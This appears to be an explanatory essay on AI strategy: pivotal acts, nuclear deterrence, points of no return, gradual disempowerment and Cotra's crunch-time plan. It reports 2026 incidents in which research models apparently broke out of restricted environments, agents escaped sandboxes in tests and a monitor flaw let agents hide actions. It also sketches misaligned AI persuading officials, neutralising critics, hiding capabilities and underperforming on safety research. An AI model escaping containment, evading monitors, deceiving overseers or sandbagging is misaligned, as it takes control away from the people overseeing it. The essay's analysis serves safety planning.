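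Submarines are the hardest targets because they can stay underwater for months and hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works in seawater, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could confuse it by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. On land, the defender could put netting over roads or build decoy launchers. These methods are cheap, and a country with mediocre AI could use them.

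The attacker also has to find every weapon. The table gives the chance of destroying all of them if each one is equally vulnerable and the outcomes are independent. The figures are illustrative and count each submarine or launcher as one weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 60% | about 0.6% | 5 |
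| 99% | about 90% | about 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 99% | about 90% | 0.1 |

If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with a 99% chance of hitting each of 100 weapons would probably miss at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, though. A new detection method might find every submarine, or one successful trick by the defender might hide them all. This could make complete success more likely than the table suggests, but it would also make complete failure more likely. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target.

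A leader would therefore have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's report that it had found everything. Lalwani doubts a president would believe the report. Even a president who did might refuse to launch for moral or political reasons, as American leaders did when only the United States had atomic bombs. An AI that had seized control of a state might not have those scruples, but it would still have to consider how retaliation would affect the power stations and chip factories it needed.

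A fast takeoff weakens this protection but doesn't remove it. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt their forces. If the leader had to fill the ocean with sensors or build a huge missile shield, its rivals would see the work and could respond. If it only used better AI to analyse data it already had, they might never know that their submarines had become easier to find. Cyberattacks on command networks might be equally hard to detect in advance. The leader could then have a brief opportunity to attack, but it would still struggle to know whether the attack would work.

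Nuclear weapons deter conquest better than they deter a narrower pivotal act. Winter-Levy says they set an upper limit on coercion because a state may risk nuclear war to protect its territory or government. It is much less likely to do so over a corrupted training run. MAIM assumes that states can sabotage one another's AI projects without starting a nuclear war. A leading state could act on the same assumption and disable its rivals' projects while continuing its own. But to end the acute risk period, it would have to stop them from rebuilding for years. The longer it kept this up, the more its rivals would see the sabotage as a threat to their survival, which is what nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

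## Points of no return that nobody recognises at the time

If rival states can disable one another's AI projects, there may never be a clean moment when one actor can settle the outcome alone. But people could still lose the ability to change the outcome. If things end badly and could have ended well, there was a last chance to prevent the bad outcome, whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

A point of no return is the time after which people who want to change the outcome no longer can. Since correcting his argument about leads, Kokotajlo has paid more attention to such points than to decisive strategic advantages. He describes one as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, but adds that it probably won't be a single day. For example, a government that runs its ministries on one company's AI could probably change supplier in the first year, while officials still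 remember how to do the work themselves. Ten years later, changing supplier might mean closing the tax office for months. No single contract or retirement would have made the difference, so nobody could name the year it became too late.

### Why economic output may give no warning

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that a point of no return will probably come before world economic growth accelerates. AI capabilities would cause both, but the capabilities responsible and the delay before each effect could differ. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar.

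One reason to expect a point of no return before AI accelerates the whole economy is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Accelerating the economy requires AI to do a large number of jobs more cheaply than people can, but a single system that costs $1 million a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Conquest can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, while new factories and robots take years to design, test and build.

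An AI with the wrong goals might at first need only to neutralise the people likely to stop it, rather than conquer anything. Its position would then improve with time. When Kokotajlo wrote, he thought those people were a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" with blogs. If the method meant to make an AI safe has failed and a few critics suspect this, the AI only has to help convince officials that the method worked, which many respected people will already be saying. This would be harder in 2026, when heads of government discuss AI safety, but officials still depend on AI companies to tell them whether a safety method works.

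People could also pass a point of no return by using AI that has no goals of its own. A company that dismisses the risks might use its best system to win the public argument about them. AI propaganda might leave voters and officials unable to agree on basic facts. Or rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so it would never appear in sales figures.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people. It persuades the government that certain restrictions will keep it safe, and the point of no return soon passes. Because the AGI is expensive and the restrictions take time to overcome, output accelerates gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. But the years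 of rapid growth come too late to serve as a warning.

### What growth looked like during the European conquests

Kokotajlo's main historical comparison is with European expansion. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans from forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks other peoples could do little by then to prevent European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

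One reader replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700 in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even the first of these rates was fast by the standards of earlier history, though they all look tiny now. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better indicator than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his view less than he had thought.

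His date of 1700 also looks too early as a point of no return for everyone outside Europe, because China still largely dictated the terms on which Europeans could trade there until the Opium War. Historians can still argue about the date three centuries later, which suggests how hard the point of no return would have been to recognise at the time.

Christiano still expects output to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo's later comments on his own post, Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so each generation can speed up the economy before a substantially better one exists. Slow adoption so far favours Kokotajlo's view, though later systems may be easier to adopt. Another commenter quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who say that a major new technology may reduce output at first because companies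 have to pay for restructuring. Growth could therefore look disappointing while the technology was becoming dangerous.

Economic figures can at least limit how late the point of no return could come. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by military force alone. The point of no return would have to come before an AI had that much, possibly long before.

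### Institutions that stop needing people

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a slower kind of failure, in which machine learning improves our ability to "get what we can measure". For example, a school might use AI to raise test scores every year while pupils learned less and less, and anyone who checked the scores would think the school was improving. He also warned that training could produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Kokotajlo has said that a version of this second failure seemed to him the most plausible route to catastrophe.

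*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI sought power. It says economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI does all this better, there is less to keep the systems serving people. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up by one of the same researchers, says that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are extremely useful to it.

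In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI takes over the work, they will need another source of income, or companies will have little reason to make things for them.

Governments have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive for the same reason, especially if machines had also replaced its soldiers and police.

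Cultures have had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could keep such an ideology alive and spread it, it could do far more harm before dying out.

These changes can reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI can use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers, and then replace more of them. Attempts to fix one problem may also make another worse. For instance, if a government taxed AI to support unemployed people, they would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

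Ordinary statistics might look excellent even as a point of no return passes. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wage data would therefore look best shortly before the collapse.

### Who would lose influence

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the AI and other capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Most people own little capital, so power could become extremely concentrated, but some people would still hold it. The post questions how competition could disempower President Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies if they had honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them. Its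 guess is that, if researchers solved technical alignment, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

For someone who owns no capital, though, the distinction matters little in practice, because either outcome could leave her permanently without influence. But wealth doesn't guarantee influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see industrialisation happening, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power ended up as figureheads.

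The post also describes how everyone might still lose power. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI systems, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. This requires slight misalignment to go unfixed for years. According to the post, that probably wouldn't last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve the problem or deliberately sabotage the work.

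Several commenters in an online discussion titled *Gradual disempowerment* argue that if everyone had an AI that did what they wanted, people would ask it where society was heading and change course if they disliked the answer. One commenter, who can see both sides, replies with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. If a man doesn't want to question his beliefs or think about an unpleasant future, an obedient AI will respect that, even if he ends up miserable. An AI that changed his mind for his own good might do better, but its developers would have to get its judgement right the first time, because he would no longer control it.

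The criticism most relevant to timing is that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that we will understand the danger much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help, so it favours leaving most of the work until later. This is sensible if people can still respond by then, but *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo that they may not be able to. He thinks people will delegate more to AI because AI is more efficient, and that their own abilities will then decline until they can hardly resist. The post adds that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that is wrong, people may already have less time than the argument suggests.

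Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks stories of gradual decline leave out conflict. They include many ways for AI's influence to grow but hardly any for people to push back. People who were losing their jobs and political influence would organise, and others would organise against them. Jedlička also expects people to react to AI before it arrives. If enough customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the belief that superintelligence is near could cause an upheaval even if it were wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that society will drift quietly into disaster. But a late, frightened reaction might also do harm, for instance if a government took emergency powers and never gave them up.

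### Choosing when to act

Suppose a group of governments can make one serious attempt to change course. Each year they understand the problem better but have less power to do anything about it. The numbers below are invented. The last column assumes that a wrong action is as likely to take effect as the right one and would do as much harm as the right one would do good.

| Year | Chance the right action would still work | Chance of knowing the right action | Chance of success | Chance of helping minus chance of harming |
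|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.95 | about 0.10 | 0.09 |

The governments have the best chance of success if they act in year 2, and year 3 is nearly as good. Nothing happens in year 2 that would let them recognise this. They have lost only a little power, and they are as likely to be wrong as right about what to do. If they insist on being 90% sure, they will wait until year 4, when they will almost certainly know what they should have done but have only about a 10% chance of success.

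The table contains no obvious point of no return, because the chance of success never reaches zero. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* proposes treating the point of no return as a distribution over time and paying most attention to the period when the risk rises fastest. In this example, the governments lose power fastest after year 2, which is also when the harm from waiting starts to exceed the value of what they learn by waiting.

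Waiting is more reasonable if mistakes are dangerous. In the last column, the best time to act is year 3, and acting in year 1 is much worse than doing nothing. Governments should therefore want more certainty before bombing a data centre than before requiring companies to report their training runs, since they can repeal a reporting rule. Even if mistakes are very harmful, year 4 is a poor time to act.

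Learning faster would help more than choosing the best year. If the governments reached each level of knowledge a year earlier, their chance of success in year 2 would rise from 0.35 to 0.56. But if their power stayed at 0.9 throughout, they should wait until year 4. So the case for acting early depends on how quickly people are losing influence, which nobody has measured well.

### Signs that arrive in time

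A plan that waits for a clear sign needs one that appears while people can still respond. A sudden doubling of world output would be hard to miss, but Kokotajlo argues that it might come years too late. He thinks AI companies' share prices would be a better indicator, though still not a great one, since investors try to anticipate profits. In the discussion of his corrected argument about leads, he suggests listing the skills that could cause a point of no return and finding a separate measure for each. For example, a measure of how well AI can persuade officials might give a warning long before AI visibly affected growth.

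Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Adoption surveys miss this because they count a firm where AI chooses the suppliers the same as one where it drafts emails. A ministry could also switch off its AI for a week each year and see whether its staff could still do the work. If they managed easily one year and could barely cope the next, the ministry would have a warning it could act on.

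Repeated surprise is another useful sign. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggests asking whether influential people thought a new capability was very unlikely a year before it appeared. Officials who keep making this mistake probably understand the situation less well than they think, which makes waiting for certainty riskier.

Some measurements are easy to manipulate. A company that reports on its own AI has reasons to make the results look good, and an AI that wanted more freedom might hide what it could do. Outside inspectors and surprise tests would make manipulation harder. Governments would also save time if they agreed in advance what to do if a measurement crossed some threshold. Otherwise they could easily lose that time arguing about whether the measurement was correct. But limits on AI usually sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies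 would have reasons to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind countries that didn't.

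## Crunch time as a period to plan for

Even if no single moment decides the outcome, some months or years may matter far more than others. Crunch time is the usual name for the short period just before and during the arrival of the most dangerous AI systems, when many people expect actions to matter most. Planning for it requires some idea of when it will start and how long it will last, but people who use the term disagree about both.

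### When crunch time starts and ends

In a 2021 LessWrong post, *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, Eli Tyre discussed a claim he had sometimes heard, that nobody can tell years ahead which alignment research will help, so most of the useful work will happen in the last few years, or even months, before AGI. He asked what people should do in the meantime if this was true.

A later post, *Slowing AI*, places crunch time shortly before somebody deploys the "critical" models. It gives several reasons why an extra month might be more useful then. Researchers will have better AI to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems look like, and governments will be paying more attention. A company also can't make a dangerous model safe before it exists. The post concludes that time near that point is probably more valuable, but that much depends on whether people realise they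 are close to it.

Both posts define the start of crunch time by counting back from an event that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can be sure it has begun until it is nearly over. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ajeya Cotra instead defines crunch time as the period from when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company until AI becomes too powerful to control. A company could in principle notice the start of this period and tell everyone else.

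Cotra usually puts the length of this period at 12 months, but at one point she says "six months or 12 months or 18 months", and at another she mentions windows of two and even six years. The 12-month figure is her guess for how long the period would last if nobody slows down.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed her on 20 October 2025, she expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. But in the transcript, she gives that date for AI that beats the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer, which is a broader milestone. AI research could be automated earlier, so her crunch time might start before the 2030s.

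Tyre's crunch time ends with AGI, while Cotra's begins at roughly the point many people would call AGI, so the two periods might barely overlap. AGI has also become a poor marker for the end of a period. Cotra describes a panel on which about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker meaning of AGI.

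### Cotra's plan

The first step is to detect that AI is speeding up AI research. Companies publish test scores when they release a model, but a company might have a much better model that it uses only internally. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. She also wants to know what fraction of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, because research is slower when people have to approve everything. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, though it would come late.

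She prefers that companies publish this information rather than give it only to a government office. An office with 10 or even 50 staff might misread the evidence, or read it correctly and be ignored. She compares raising the alarm to the start of Covid-19, when all of society had to take part in the discussion. She thinks it would help a great deal if a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan looked at the data and publicly changed his mind.

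The second step is to move AI labour from making AI more capable to protecting people from it. AI systems would work on alignment, find and fix software flaws before attackers could use them, and help detect and treat new diseases. They might also help people make better collective decisions, for example by finding terms that rival governments could both accept. If the available AI was good at programming but poor at biology, a company could use it to build a system better at biology.

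The third step is to check this work well enough to rely on it. An AI with the wrong goals would have reasons to do bad alignment research, but Cotra points out that the same is true of work on disease or computer security, since a well-defended society is harder to take over. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little gives the AI the power to take over. She is fairly optimistic that early systems can do useful work under close supervision. Each generation would then help make the next one safe.

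Cotra would combine all of this with a slowdown. If a clear warning came, she would want the transition to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. She would rather the world moved forward slowly than stopped for ten years and then jumped. She describes a range of options, from putting all AI labour into capabilities to putting in none, which would be a pause.

Moving along this scale matters a great deal. Suppose the AI workforce stays the same size, and uncontrollable AI arrives once capabilities work has received the equivalent of 12 months of the whole workforce's effort. Shifting some of that effort to protective work would then both increase protection and delay the danger.

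| Share of AI labour on capabilities | Time until uncontrollable AI | Protective work done, in time of the whole workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 12 months | about 9 hours |
| 90% | about 13 months | about 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 10 years | 9 years |

The times in the table are far too precise, because real AI workers would improve along the way and a company's rivals might not slow down with it. But on these figures, a company that moves a tenth of its AI labour to protection gains only about a month, while one that moves nine tenths gains nine years.

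### What has to be true for the plan to work

The plan requires a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet too dangerous to use. Cotra thinks this period has to last at least six months without heroic efforts to prolong it. If an AI goes from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days, as Byrnes fears, people probably won't notice until it is too late.

The AI also has to be good at the kinds of work that would help. Cotra imagines systems that are very good at making AI learn more efficiently but useless at everything else. People would know that crunch time had started, but the months would pass without any AI that could help them. She thinks alignment research is fairly safe from this problem because much of it resembles ordinary AI research. Diplomacy and moral philosophy are further from what companies train their systems to do.

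Outsiders have to be able to buy AI labour. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy when she gave the interview, and it was considering whether to set aside billions of dollars for this. More than 80% of its grant money then went on salaries. In crunch time, most of it might go on computing instead, if AI companies were willing to sell it. A company with a large lead might keep its best AI to itself, or charge far more than a charity could pay because it wanted the chips for its own research. Cotra suggests that a funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, though it would still need an agreement to run the latest models.

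She expects access to be fairly good at first, because the leading companies will probably be within about a month of one another and will need the revenue. She is much less sure about access later, when accelerating progress could turn small gaps into large ones.

Cotra most doubts the assumption that companies will keep their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in some form that they will use AI to make later AI safe. None had said what share of its AI labour it would use for this. Cotra can imagine a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers putting only 100 of them on safety, which is the first row of the table. She considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail, ahead of alignment proving too difficult.

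A law could set a minimum share for safety research, but inspectors would have to decide what counts, and Cotra doubts governments have people with the technical knowledge to do that. Companies could agree on a share among themselves, though she thinks that would probably conflict with competition law. She would like them to raise the share gradually as their AI improves, since large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly.

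Funders have the same difficulty. At Open Philanthropy, a grant proposal might pass through two to four layers of approval, and nobody would let a junior employee decide to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. If an organisation took three months to agree on a new procedure, it would use up a quarter of a 12-month crunch time before buying anything.

### How this differs from a pivotal act

A developer who planned to burn every rival's GPUs would need to choose a moment, act alone and succeed on the first attempt. Cotra's plan takes months or years and needs several companies, as well as governments, funders and independent researchers. If one laboratory's alignment work proved useless, another's might still help.

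Most of the plan can also be changed as people learn. A company that moves half of its AI labour to safety in March can move more in April, or move some of it back. A government whose data centres have been destroyed, by contrast, will still treat that as an attack if the attacker later changes its mind. The third step of the plan is the exception, because if people rely on an AI that has been deceiving them and let it design its successors, they may not get another chance.

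Preparing for crunch time doesn't require a dominant lead, but a lead still helps. *Slowing AI* says a company can "burn" its lead, meaning that if it is six months ahead, it can spend those months on safety without falling behind. It can spend them only once, so a lead burned early is not available in crunch time. This affects which policies are wise. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would stop the leaders while everyone else caught up, leaving the leaders less room to be careful when it mattered most. More expensive computing would slow everyone by about the same amount, so the leaders would mostly keep their lead.

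The two ideas can overlap, because a company could use crunch time to prepare a pivotal act or to make itself as powerful as a state. Cotra calls the latter "a very evil strategy", but thinks it might tempt a company whose competitors were far behind.

### The first attempts to slow down, in 2026

Less than a year after Cotra described the plan, something like a rehearsal of it followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model that it had never released and was running with reduced safeguards.

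OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

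OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used to run its models. If the automated monitors find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first, and expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other AI. This is a small version of Cotra's second step, with the same difficulty about trust.

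The broader calls to slow down came in September, when AI company employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" and Anthropic's chief executive linked to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take control of computers across the whole internet.

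Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models do show how things go wrong, so "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access to work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

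This is very close to Tyre's reasoning of five years earlier and is good evidence that at least one leading developer believed a critical period had begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. But OpenAI's own pauses look more like a response to an accident, because OpenAI set no target for how much time to gain and ended them when it had repaired its systems.

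Later in September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time also stopped running them internally. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had its own agents try to escape their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

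Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

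The two training pauses add up to 25 days, and neither stopped all research. Amodei asked for 15 to 30 times as long. A company whose research had doubled in speed could stop all research for 25 days in every 150 and still progress at about 1.7 times its old rate.

Research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, as far as outsiders could tell. In November, METR published findings from several months of access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the main ones ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed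 the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

That is not yet the start of crunch time by her definition. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but thought progress could speed up further. METR's study covers the period before Amodei's essay and some weeks after it, so it can't show whether his call to slow down had any effect.

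Developments since then have mostly concerned measurement and inspection. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get far less access than Altman promised. *AI #196*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and suggested that companies use this measure to pace development. Gwern's old objection applies to this measure, because such scores fall smoothly without showing which abilities will appear next. Amodei followed with a second essay, on what AI legislation should contain.

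Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. These releases are consistent with Amodei's proposal, since he never asked companies to stop releasing models. But by early December, nobody had announced a limit on any company's pace.

### Whether anyone can see the start

One objection to planning for crunch time is that people will recognise its start only afterwards. The events of 2026 partly support this objection. The faster progress that METR measured goes back to October 2025, the month of Cotra's interview, but METR published its estimate 13 months later. Mowshowitz notes that even Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies these questions closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have thought the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

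Publishing more would help, but companies have reasons to resist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. He may well be right, but without those details other researchers can't check the most important conclusions. Measurement is also becoming harder for technical reasons, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

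The best reply is that nobody needs to identify the first day of crunch time unless their plan is to do nothing until an alarm sounds. If companies move more labour to safety each time AI takes over more of their research, they lose weeks rather than the whole period when they misjudge a change or notice it late.

### An excuse to wait

The idea of crunch time can also encourage delay. If most useful work happens at the end, a company can justify doing little now and can always say the end is not yet near. Amodei's argument about 2023 shows how easily this happens. He may be right that alignment researchers would have learned little from weak models, but governments could have used those years to hire experts and prepare laws. In September 2026, he complained that "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

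Cotra wants people to start now on the work that AI will be least able to speed up later, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. A treaty between the United States and China also needs years of discussion before officials will consider it seriously, and negotiators will still have to meet in person, however good their AI is. She also urges governments to adopt AI early, so that regulators don't end up with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars.

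For the most part, slowing down now doesn't prevent anyone from slowing down later. *Slowing AI* argues that a policy that works today would make similar policies more likely later. The main exception is when a company slows down by using up its lead, because it can't use the same lead again.

### Competition for the extra time

A more serious worry is that competition will use up whatever time people gain. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientists have sometimes held back, as genetic researchers did after the 1975 Asilomar conference, but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for customers before going public, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei shares some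 of that fear and wants tighter controls on chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes accept delays and a large bill for monitoring while its rivals keep working, even when no law requires it to. But OpenAI was responding to a public embarrassment and a risk to its own systems. Giving up a year for everyone's benefit is a much larger sacrifice, and a company is unlikely to make it without some way to check that its rivals are doing the same. Evaluators inside the companies are therefore more important than they might seem, provided they see enough to detect cheating.

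Slowing public releases but not research would make things worse. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops advanced models, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a dangerous model can prevent misuse. But if research continued at full speed in private, outsiders would no longer be able to tell how fast AI was improving, and the people working on defence would have to use older systems. This would violate two of the assumptions behind Cotra's plan.

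### More than one crunch time

Different dangers may also peak at different times. Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet implies a date between March and September 2027, years before Cotra's date for AI that outperforms every human expert. In biology, a specialised system might be able to design a dangerous virus before any AI could plan the defence against it. A funder that saved all its money until AI automated AI research would spend it too late to address either danger.

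*AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If this is typical, AI could speed up capability research for some time before anyone can trust it with the safety research that is supposed to keep pace. Developers would also have to find out whether such a system lacks the skill or is holding back, since more training might fix the first problem but hide the second.

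Planners can give each danger its own dates and warning signs. Hospitals and power companies would treat the next year as crunch time for computer security and use AI they can already buy to repair their systems. Governments would build up medical stockpiles on a longer schedule, and AI companies would tie their safety work to how much of their research AI was doing. This approach is harder to organise than a single countdown, and people would have to stay alert for years, through several alarms that may be false.

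## Whether the argument makes the idea of a pivotal act obsolete

Cotra's plan for crunch time contains no single decisive step. If a gradual takeoff also offers no clean moment, people might as well stop talking about pivotal acts. But that conclusion is too quick, because the idea combines three claims:

1. Somebody will be able to carry out a pivotal act.
2. Humanity will probably not survive advanced AI unless somebody does.
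3. AI developers should plan to do it.

Each claim can be true without the others. A patient may need a kidney transplant when no donor is available, and a surgeon may be able to perform an operation that the patient doesn't need. Even if an operation is both possible and necessary, an untrained relative shouldn't attempt it at home.

The argument against clean moments directly concerns only whether a pivotal act will be possible, and it applies only to acts that one actor carries out against opposition. It can't show that such an act is unnecessary. If strong defences stop a careful company from disabling a reckless one, the reckless company remains a danger. The argument does affect planning indirectly, because there is little point in preparing for years for an opportunity that won't come.

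### Many contributions instead of one act

Christiano rejects the idea more broadly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided", and that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for aligned AI to reduce the risk greatly. Aligned systems can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

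Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, an AI that escapes into a world full of insecure computers can take over thousands of them and run copies of itself. If companies have already used AI to fix the security flaws and put their idle chips to work, the same AI will find much less to take. These repairs could add up to a large difference even though each one is small.

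Fixing security flaws also makes a pivotal act harder, because a company would need those flaws to disable its rivals' data centres. This matters little if the fixes also remove the danger, but they might not. A state could guard its data centres so well that nobody outside could stop a reckless project inside one.

Christiano also objects to the method. Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve a laboratory that gains overwhelming power and uses it to impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate anything else, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how effectively they would respond. He would rather pursue the policy through ordinary politics. He admits that success would be historically unusual, but thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky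 thinks humanity's survival is.

He thinks AI systems might still take power in an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for people to resist and possibly no clear warning. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky mainly because he expects AI to become useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI to generate research ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before it can double the speed of AI research. By the time it can double that speed, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He says he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them, so they are best read as an experienced researcher's forecast.

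### The cost of planning one

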